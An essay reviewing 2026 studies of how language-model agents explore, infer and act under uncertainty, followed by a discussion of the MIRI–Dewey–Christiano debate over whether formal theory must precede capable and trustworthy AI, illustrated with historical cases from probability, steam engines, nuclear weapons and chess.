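In a bandit game, every pull both earns money and provides information, so a poor score does not show whether the player gathered information badly or used it badly. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons 2 to 15 times for no reward, then names the biased one. If the first press of button A shows red, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is the biased button from 25% to 37.5%. Green lowers it to 6.3%. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased.

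The 46 people who completed the experiment were right about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. An optimal player would be right 67.8% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often each player would have been right with the same presses but perfect reasoning about them. The gap between that figure and the optimal player's accuracy measures poor choice of evidence, and the gap between that figure and the player's actual accuracy measures poor inference.

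Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor choice of evidence by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at inference. All of them chose evidence less well than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one condition. Too little reasoning does not seem to be the cause, because gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning when choosing evidence than when giving its final answer.

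*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning made language models behave more like people in simple bandit tasks, but the models still struggled to direct their exploration in complex ones. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit strategies consistently outscored models in interactive search tasks.

### Stated intentions in biochemistry experiments

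The September 2026 study *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found that models overreacted to new data. It also compared what the models said about exploring with what they did. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets of past experiments. In the largest, a model chose ten of 159,129 protein variants in each of ten rounds and received the measured result for each variant it chose. A second language model read the reasoning and rated how strongly the first intended to explore.

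The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not correlated with choosing rarer candidates or candidates less like those already tested, and it was only weakly correlated with how much of the search space the choices covered. The models kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the prompt. Telling them to explore changed none of these measures. The paper concludes that the models try to explore but cannot identify the most informative candidates.

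The researchers then gave the models a statistical tool that predicts each candidate's result and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. In one setting, it ranks candidates by the prediction plus twice the uncertainty. A candidate with a prediction of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.9, so it ranks above one with a prediction of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which scores 0.7.

When models had the tool, those that talked more about exploring did explore more. Their choices moved about halfway toward those of statistical methods that seek out uncertain candidates. When the researchers also removed past results from the prompt, the models favored uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. But the models could then learn from past results only through the tool, so this change may partly be due to their relying more on its recommendations.

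Neither change reliably improved the results, and no configuration beat the best statistical model on average. More exploration helps only when good candidates lie far from the ones already tested.

### Recognizing a problem and responding to it

In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), newer models ordered stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks and had to write down their reasons before each order. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the state of a supplier, changed over time, and the models received only imperfect signs of them.

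The researchers scored each model's costs on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy that restocks to a fixed level and ignores the signs, and 1 is the score of a policy that tracks the hidden conditions by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest of a few actions.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
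| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models identified most problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse than the policy that ignores the signs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion but ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though the congestion was delaying them. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering far more than it could sell and paying for air freight.

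Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at acting rather than at recognizing hidden conditions, but their evidence does not fully separate the two. The detection rate does not penalize false alarms, so a model that named every possible problem every week would score 100%. A model could also recognize congestion without knowing how long it will probably last. The Bayesian policy had the true probabilities of how long congestion lasts, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the bad orders may therefore have come from wrong beliefs about the coming weeks.

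### The belief–action gap in a visible grid

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the two kinds of failure in their grid experiment. For each of gpt-oss-20b's 3,194 moves, they used probes to estimate the model's beliefs and split the expected loss into the belief–action gap and the value of the missing information.

Suppose a probe gives a 60% probability that the model is in a cell where moving up is worth 2 and moving left is worth 0, and a 40% probability that it is in a cell where moving up is worth 0 and moving left is worth 1. An agent that knew its cell would average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Without knowing the cell, the best move is up, with an expected value of 1.2. If the model instead moves left, its expected value is 0.4, an expected loss of 1.2 compared with the agent that knew its cell. Of this loss, 0.8 is the belief–action gap (1.2 − 0.4) and 0.4 is the value of knowing the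 cell (1.6 − 1.2).

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

These figures are hard to interpret because the model could see the entire grid, including its own position, and every move had a fixed result. The model had nothing to be uncertain about unless it misread the grid. The uncertainty in the table is the probe's. On states that were new to it, the probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. It read activations from only the last three tokens before the move, which may have held more information about the chosen move than about the position. If the model in the example was in the second cell and had read the grid correctly, moving left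 was the correct choice, and the calculated loss of 1.2 came entirely from the probe's error.

The values inferred from the model's moves are also rough. Those inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new moves, barely better than guessing, so the gap of 0.467 compares the model's moves with values that hardly explain them. The gap also shrank, from 0.514 to 0.288, on moves for which every probe was right both times. Misreading the position is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, but errors in the inferred values still could.

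Some of the evidence does not depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask for a move and for facts about the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's answers about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures the gap between belief and action in games by comparing a model's payoff with what it could have earned by acting on its own beliefs. The rules of a game fix its payoffs, so this comparison does not require inferred values.

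### Giving agents explicit estimates

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave agents numerical estimates of their uncertainty and told them the penalty for gathering more information. In their first test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to find a prize hidden in one of three boxes. It could guess a box or check one first, but each check multiplied the prize's value by a discount factor.

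Suppose the three boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize, which is initially worth 1. If each check reduces the prize's remaining value by a tenth, checking until the location is known is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.864, on average, while guessing immediately is worth 0.60. If each check halves the value, checking first is worth at most 0.45, so the model should guess immediately.

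The model matched the researchers' reference strategy in 94% of games when they told it the probabilities and in 23% when they did not. Much of that difference reflects missing information, since nobody can reliably follow the strategy without knowing the probabilities. A version that had the probabilities but did not reason in writing matched the strategy in only 20% of games, which is a more informative comparison. Even a small model can therefore weigh probabilities against costs if it has the numbers and reasons about them.

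The reference strategy guesses only when a box's probability exceeds the discount factor, which is not always optimal. Suppose the probabilities are 65%, 20% and 15% and the discount factor is 0.7. Guessing immediately has an expected value of 0.65, compared with about 0.63 for checking first, but the strategy checks first because 0.65 is below 0.7.

Two further tasks were more realistic. In one, the model answered trivia questions and could search for information first, but searching reduced the reward for a correct answer. If the model has a 20% chance of being right without searching and a 60% chance after searching, it should search only if more than a third of the reward would remain. The researchers estimated the chance of being right without searching from the model's verbal confidence, which they recalibrated using its results on other questions. This reduced the calibration error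 from 0.618 to 0.029. In the other task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could run tests to learn the format or try its code immediately. A small separate network estimated the probabilities of different formats from the file's name.

| Task | Average reward without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia with optional search | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Reading files | 0.229 | 0.240 |
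| Reading files, after training by reward | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The estimates raised rewards by only 3% to 5%, but they had a clearer effect on behavior. The agent trained by reward without them always ran a test before its code, whatever the relative costs, while the agent trained with them considered those costs when deciding whether to test first.

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to predict each option's payoff. Their program added the spread of the predictions to the average and chose the option with the highest total, much as UCB does. One version had the lowest regret when payoffs depended on the meaning of text. But conventional bandit methods that received the text as lists of numbers often did as well or better at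 a fraction of the cost. Like semantic entropy, repeated questioning also cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### Formal probability or better training

These aids give agents explicit numbers, but most don't come from Bayes' rule. Ding and colleagues obtained theirs by correcting the model's stated confidence and by training a network on examples, and UCB needs only averages and counts. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) argues that agents should have a separate, explicit component for deciding when to act and when to gather information. It treats Bayesian posteriors as one possible input, alongside learned estimates and fixed rules.

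The bandit results suggest that much of the problem comes from training. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model by reward on many bandits, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%. When they instead trained the model to imitate UCB, its regret was about as low as UCB's. The small recurrent networks trained on thousands of slot machines had already come close to optimal play without any built-in probabilities. But the researchers trained and tested these systems on the same kind of game, so the results do not show that the skill carries over to choosing proteins or ordering stock.

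The file-reading task is the best evidence that training by reward may not be enough. Both trained agents had the same examples linking file names to formats, but only the one with explicit estimates learned to adapt to costs. Ding and colleagues argue that a model trained for a long time on a set of questions is more likely to learn the answers than to learn to correct its confidence. But they tested only one small model and one training method. A stronger test would be to train both agents for longer, then change the tasks as well as the costs.

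All of these findings come from models weaker than the best available in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B from 2025. The biochemistry and stock-ordering experiments used several models from 2026, so their results are more likely to apply to current agents. Reasoning and further training narrowed several of the gaps in older models, and the strongest models may have narrowed them further. Models may remain weak at choosing evidence for longer, because extended reasoning improved this skill much less than it improved inference.

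## Does formal understanding have to come before capability?

Language-model agents now carry out long tasks, although nobody has a theory that explains how they weigh evidence or when they will explore. In 2015 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, argued that it would be dangerous to build a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. Probability theory was one of his main examples of the understanding that should come first.

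### Soares's argument

Soares asks whether people could write a program to solve a problem if they had unlimited computing power. Many AI problems pass this test. Suppose an indestructible box asks questions in English and scores the answers. A solver could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict the box's behavior so far, and give shorter ones more weight. It would then choose the answer with the highest predicted score under the remaining hypotheses. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, works roughly this way. It is a complete method in principle, though no real computer could run it.

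Soares's example of a problem that fails the test is making as much diamond as possible. The program would have to model the world, predict the results of its actions and choose the future that contains the most diamond. AIXI's method doesn't help, because the program receives no score. It would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares argues that if people can't write a program even for a computer with unlimited power, they probably lack important concepts as well as computing power.

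The next premise is that probability theory supplied such concepts for uncertainty. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but the theory helps designers work out where a system will succeed and where it could fail. One of Soares's examples is a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule leaves at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a network trains on the drawer of fair and bent coins, and someone then adds a two-headed coin. After ten heads in a row, an ideal network would give another head a probability of 89.6%, and it would never go above 90%, however many heads came up. A designer who knows the theory can predict this failure without running a test.

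Soares then argues that other parts of reasoning still lack a comparable theory, including logical uncertainty and models of the world at several levels of detail. Researchers could develop this theory in advance, as Andrey Kolmogorov did when he formalized probability theory. Soares thinks designers will need it because they cannot rely on trial and error to find the mistakes of a system smarter than they are.

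Soares concedes in the essay that people working on neural networks could "probably have gotten quite far" without probability theory, by developing rough substitutes for many of its ideas. Soares expected them to struggle only when they tried to design highly reliable systems.

The success of language models is therefore not a counterexample, because answering questions passes the unlimited-computer test, and Soares described deep learning as a powerful way to solve such problems in practice. But designers learn little about the system they end up with from the fact that its task passes the test. For example, they can't tell from the ideal method for the question box whether a trained network's stated confidence will match its accuracy.

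### Building a system, explaining it and trusting it

Soares recounts a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the designs lacked the capacitors that human engineers rely on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

The search produced this circuit without any theory of radio. The researchers had to know about radio to explain why the circuit worked, or why it would stop when someone switched off the computer. If a failure would have been disastrous, they would have needed that explanation before relying on the circuit, because tests in a room with a running computer would never have revealed that the circuit depended on it.

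People who say that theory must come first may mean that engineers need it to build a capable system, to explain the system's failures, or to trust the system in settings where trial and error is too dangerous. In the concession, Soares gives up most of the claim about building. The essay is mainly about trust, but many of its historical examples are about building, so they don't automatically support its claim about trust.

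### Dewey's reply

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded MIRI. Dewey's reply, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), accepts much of the argument. Dewey agreed that some design mistakes in an advanced system would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about such a system unless they had a description of it that justified confidence. But Dewey doubted that MIRI's research would provide one.

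MIRI wanted theories in which a set of axioms completely describes some aspect of reasoning. Dewey found no case of anyone using such a theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers said AIXI had inspired their work, but Dewey considered this much weaker support than MIRI's argument required.

MYCIN is arguably the kind of case Dewey was looking for. Adams and Heckerman used the axioms of probability to explain why certainty factors could contradict themselves, and Bayesian networks then avoided several of the problems. But people wrote MYCIN's combining rule, which fits on one line. Dewey's objection is stronger for neural networks, whose rules nobody has written down.

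Dewey estimated a 25% or so chance that MIRI's theories would apply to early advanced AI systems. Dewey also estimated that the research had about a 20% chance of helping significantly with building safe systems if it matured and few people worked on anything else, but lowered this to around 10% because other research might succeed without it. These numbers are personal judgments, based partly on how few AI researchers supported the work. Dewey acknowledged that lack of support can mislead, because few philosophers advocated for MIRI's work on decision theory either, and Dewey thought that work was good philosophy. Dewey still wanted some of the research to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

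Dewey instead favored training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such systems could also learn to be calibrated and cautious. A system that recognized an unfamiliar situation, or had little confidence in its predictions, would act more conservatively and check with people more often. Dewey thought that if this approach needed deeper theory, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal the need, but accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

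Later evidence supports only part of this proposal. Language models can learn useful confidence estimates for familiar kinds of questions. But Dewey's safeguard matters most in unfamiliar situations, where learned signals have been least reliable. KataGo estimated its chance of winning as above 99% in positions its training had not prepared it for, and a probe for wrong answers did worse on new sets of questions.

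### Soares's answer and Christiano's comments

Soares replied in the discussion below Dewey's essay that MIRI did not expect an advanced system to be free of bugs or proven safe, but worried about small early choices that are hard to reverse. The designers of the programming language C made one such choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. Programs that copy text without checking its length can overwrite other data, so the choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

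Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers already had. The work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon provided better examples. Soares hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would help justify and improve practical methods, as Bayesian reasoning had. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, not to prevent one particular failure.

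This answer lowers the standard that a theory has to meet. Bayes' rule has been useful for centuries without completely describing any working AI system. But people could apply it to small problems long before computers and see that it worked. Logical induction has had no comparable use so far.

Paul Christiano, another participant in the discussion, was developing the kind of approach Dewey preferred. A person might spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system could spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor, and so on. The aim is for each system to be more capable than the last while still reasoning in ways people would endorse.

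Christiano argued that many of the problems with this approach would also arise in MIRI's. Logical inductors and the ideal predictor behind AIXI have reliability problems like those of neural networks. For example, a hypothesis may fit all the past data and still fail badly in a new situation. The most promising remedies seemed to apply to both approaches. Researchers could look inside the hypotheses, search for inputs that cause failures, or let a system act only when several predictors agree. Christiano thought this was a reason to work on the shared problems before questions such as logical uncertainty.

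Suppose two predictors have agreed on 1,000 past cases, but on the next case one predicts that an action is safe and the other that it is harmful. A system that requires agreement would stop and ask. This safeguard fails if all the predictors make the same mistake. That is a real danger, since several Go programs shared KataGo's weakness.

Another commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that it was also much more concrete, with some of it already written as code, which made it easier to criticize.

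Another comment in the discussion argued that any missing fundamental insights were unlikely to be the key to building highly capable or safe AI, but might be crucial for being confident that it was safe.

Another compared MIRI's work to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data and can end up waiting for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state the requirement that any process that asks for a resource eventually gets it, then check a design against it. This makes one kind of failure much easier to avoid, although the logic does not describe the whole program. A theory of uncertain reasoning could be valuable in the same way, even if it never provided the complete description MIRI hoped for.

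### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the assumption behind MIRI's program "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Ngo used the term for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness. An object's momentum is always its mass times its velocity, but an organism's fitness depends on its genes, body and surroundings in ways that no short equation fully captures. If intelligence is like fitness, researchers can still say true and useful things about it, but they should not expect a compact theory that makes precise predictions about every intelligent system.

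Because the participants did not agree on what their disagreement was about, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Rice, 2020) divides the debate into several possible worlds, each with its own case for MIRI's research and its own objections. In one, theory only has to make people less confused, so that they can recognize safety problems and describe them clearly. In another, it has to be precise enough for engineers to design an entire system from it.

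The required precision matters because engineers build in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers can rely on the result without thinking about the circuits that compute it, and can build a search engine on millions of such steps. If a theory is only roughly right, errors add up from one layer to the next. Skeptics doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to support many layers, and thought a vague one would not extend to real neural networks. Defenders replied that an argument for safety does not need an exact model of the whole system if it depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

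Probability theory partly fits both sides of the analogy. Its rules are as exact as the formula for momentum, and they apply to coins, diseases and stock prices. But the rules do not supply the prior or the likelihoods, which for an open question about world events can be as hard to specify as an organism's fitness. Murphy ran into this difficulty in a forecasting experiment that used Bayes' rule explicitly.

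### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended MIRI-style theoretical research, arguing that researchers already have enough experience of agents and need to understand it better rather than collect more. Altair's closest comparison was computer science, where people invented general-purpose programming languages before building general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help at this stage, and had no theory ready to test after more than three years of work.

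A critic in the comments answered that current language models are easy to test and that people are also partly agents. The critic saw little reason to expect a theory of agents to apply to the first powerful AI systems if it didn't apply to either of these. Altair replied that the goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offered a prediction of this kind. Wyeth had expected language models to be reasonably good, without special training, at predicting sequences produced by random programs, the setting in which Solomonoff's ideal predictor is optimal. An experiment found that they were. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and the prediction concerns what models can do rather than how they might fail, but it is still a case where a formal theory led to a test that real systems passed.

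In the same discussion, Ngo reported having "changed my position dramatically" and now holding a view very close to realism about rationality. A year later, in *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) returned to Christiano's prediction of "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable system that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have vindicated this prediction. But in Ngo's view, Christiano's framework overlooked the possibility that people could build such a system without a theory of intelligence and then use one to make it safe. Ngo now supports theoretical research for that purpose.

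On this view, theory is still needed to trust capable AI, even if it is not needed to build it. More practically minded researchers also see a gap between capability and trust. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become better aligned by several measures, such as how well they follow their specifications, but that the improvement has not been enough for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. This is compatible with Soares's worry, but it does not show that a formal theory is the remedy.

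### Judging risk before and after 1654

Historians often date the mathematics of probability to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about gambling. People had been making decisions about risk long before then. Italian merchants insured ships in the 14th century and charged more for dangerous voyages.

Gamblers could also judge chances accurately. Early in the 17th century, Galileo tried to explain why players who threw three dice considered a total of 10 a better bet than 9. The two seemed equally likely because each total can arise from six combinations of numbers, but some combinations can fall in more ways than others. Of the 216 possible throws, 27 give a total of 10 and 25 give 9. Experienced players had detected the difference between 12.5% and 11.6% without a theory to explain it.

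In less familiar cases, experience was not enough. Pascal and Fermat, for example, discussed how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose two players have each staked 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. In 1494, Luca Pacioli had proposed dividing the stakes in proportion to the rounds won, which would give the leader about 43 coins. Pascal looked at the next round instead. If the leader won it, they would take all 64 coins, and if the other player won it, the score would be level and each player should get 32. The leader should therefore get the average of 64 and 32, which is 48.

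Pacioli's rule gives absurd results in other cases. If the players stop after one round, it gives everything to the winner of that round, even in a game of a hundred rounds. Merchants and gamblers did not need probability theory to act sensibly in everyday situations. The theory helped most in unfamiliar situations, which is also where Soares expected AI designers to need it.

The later history fits Soares's argument less well. Kolmogorov published the modern axioms in 1933, 279 years after the letters. By then, insurers, astronomers and physicists had been using probability successfully for generations. The earlier theory lacked firm foundations and led to paradoxes, as Soares says, but even this partial theory was enough for a great deal of reliable work.

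### Steam engines and nuclear weapons

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen's engine did depend on some earlier science. It condensed steam to create a partial vacuum so that air pressure pushed a piston down, and experimenters had demonstrated the force of air pressure in the previous century. In the 1760s, James Watt greatly improved the engine by condensing the steam in a separate chamber, so that the engine no longer cooled and reheated its cylinder at every stroke. Watt's friend Joseph Black had studied the heat that steam absorbs and releases, but Watt denied that the separate condenser came from Black's theory.

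Carnot's theory added a limit on efficiency that engineers could not have established by tinkering. In its modern form, the limit means that an engine taking in heat at 100°C and releasing it at 30°C can turn at most about 19% of that heat into work. With it, they could work out how much of an engine's waste they could hope to avoid.

Theory was less important for making steam engines safe. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the 19th century, and engineers reduced the danger largely through inspections and rules based on past accidents. Soares considered this kind of trial and error too dangerous for very powerful AI. Steam engines are therefore evidence against the claim that theory must come before capability, but they are weak evidence about systems whose first serious accident might be impossible to recover from.

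Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. *Agent foundations* notes that physicists got the first nuclear reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Before the first bomb test in 1945, they had to consider whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by experiment, but their calculations indicated that it would not happen.

Even in nuclear physics, theory depended on experiments. Before physicists built the first reactor, they measured about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test released about 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands. A theory can justify trust in an untested system, but only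 if it includes everything that significantly affects how the system behaves.

### Shannon's chess paper

Soares's favorite example is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax because no calculating machine could play chess. The machine was a hoax, but in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly.

The method works backward from the end of a chess game. A program labels every final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White. If White is to move in an earlier position and at least one move leads to a win, that position is a win. If every move leads to a loss, the position is a loss, and otherwise it is a draw. The program treats Black's moves the same way with the goals reversed, and continues back to the starting position. Shannon calculated that this would take more than 10^90 years even at a million lines of play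 per second. He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that counts, for example, nine points for a queen and five for a rook.

Strong programs came later and used these ideas. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in a match in 1997, searched a tree of possible moves, and so does AlphaZero. In chess, then, theory came before capability, though this doesn't show that every chess-playing machine needed the theory. In 1912, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could win the endgame of king and rook against a lone king.

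Shannon's method also applies to Go, but Go programs did not beat top professionals until 2016. Researchers had known for decades how an unlimited computer could play Go perfectly, but they lacked a good way to judge positions that no program could search to the end. They got one by training networks rather than from a theory of such judgments. Soares's test therefore identified the part of the problem that people already understood. Handling uncertainty was left for later, and engineers made progress on it without a general theory.

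### The selection problem

Anyone can make a convincing list of theories that came before a technology, or of technologies that came before their theory. Soares writes that many people who tried to put foundations under a new field have succeeded. But if 100 groups tried and five succeeded, a list of the five would look impressive while leaving out the other 95. The critic in Altair's discussion similarly argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful, while most of the rest never finds a practical use.

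Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few theoretical successes, such as information theory, have been valuable enough to make up for many failures. This is a good argument for funding some theory, but it does not show that any particular program is likely to succeed or that engineers should wait for it.

Lists can also misdescribe their examples. Altair wrote that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one pointed out that Turing was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, namely whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable. Altair admitted not being very confident in the claim. Turing's work did come before electronic computers, but it is weak evidence that researchers can identify the theory a future technology will need and deliberately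 develop it.

A fairer comparison would take theoretical research programs chosen before anyone knew their results and count how many helped engineers build, explain or trust something. No participant in this debate offered such a comparison.

### Two readings of modern AI

On one reading, modern AI shows that capability can come first. Engineers introduced the transformer in 2017 with no theory of how it would represent uncertainty. In 2022, researchers discovered that base language models were well calibrated on some kinds of questions, but a detailed explanation wasn't proposed until 2025. Researchers didn't find belief states in the activations of small transformers until 2024. Nobody had designed these properties, and most of the engineers who scaled the models up were not looking for them.

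On the other reading, probability theory was present from the start. It gave engineers a very good theory of what to reward, although they had no theory of what networks would learn. Language models learn by minimizing log loss, which comes from statistics and information theory. Researchers judge them with the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950, and use Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, as a baseline for models playing bandit games.

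The choice of loss function shows how much knowing probability theory may have mattered. Training on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would have taught networks to turn a 70% chance into a 100% forecast. Engineers who knew no probability theory might have noticed the overconfident answers and tried other formulas until one worked better. That would have been one of the rough substitutes that Soares expected. But they would have needed some idea of calibration to recognize the problem. Nobody can say how long this would have taken, because no community of neural-network researchers has ever worked without knowing probability theory.

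Researchers also used older theory to decide what to look for inside trained networks. Shai and colleagues searched for a fractal because the mathematics of hidden Markov models predicted one, and Mikulik and colleagues could compare a network's memory with counts of wins and losses because theorists had already shown that those counts were sufficient. Without such predictions, both groups would have had only unlabeled activations to study. Other findings required experiments, because probability theory did not predict that some networks would encode uncertainty in how sparse their activity was, or that Gemma would store an evaluation of its answer at a line break.

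The two readings are compatible because one concerns a theory of ideal prediction, which came before the networks, and the other concerns theories of how particular networks make their predictions, which came afterward. The theory of ideal prediction helped engineers build the systems and helped researchers explain several of their failures, including the overconfidence that results when training rewards only right answers. Neither kind of theory has yet produced a guarantee of how a large model will behave in situations unlike its training.

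The strongest evidence for Soares's view would be a theory that predicted a serious failure before anyone had observed it. Dewey thought that attempts to apply axiomatic theories to real systems would be the most likely reason to become more optimistic about MIRI's research. A commenter in the same discussion suggested AlphaGo as a test case, since its whole task is to judge the results of calculations it cannot finish. Five years later, researchers found a serious failure involving rings of stones in KataGo, a program of the same type. They found it by training an opponent against KataGo, not by using the theory of logical induction.
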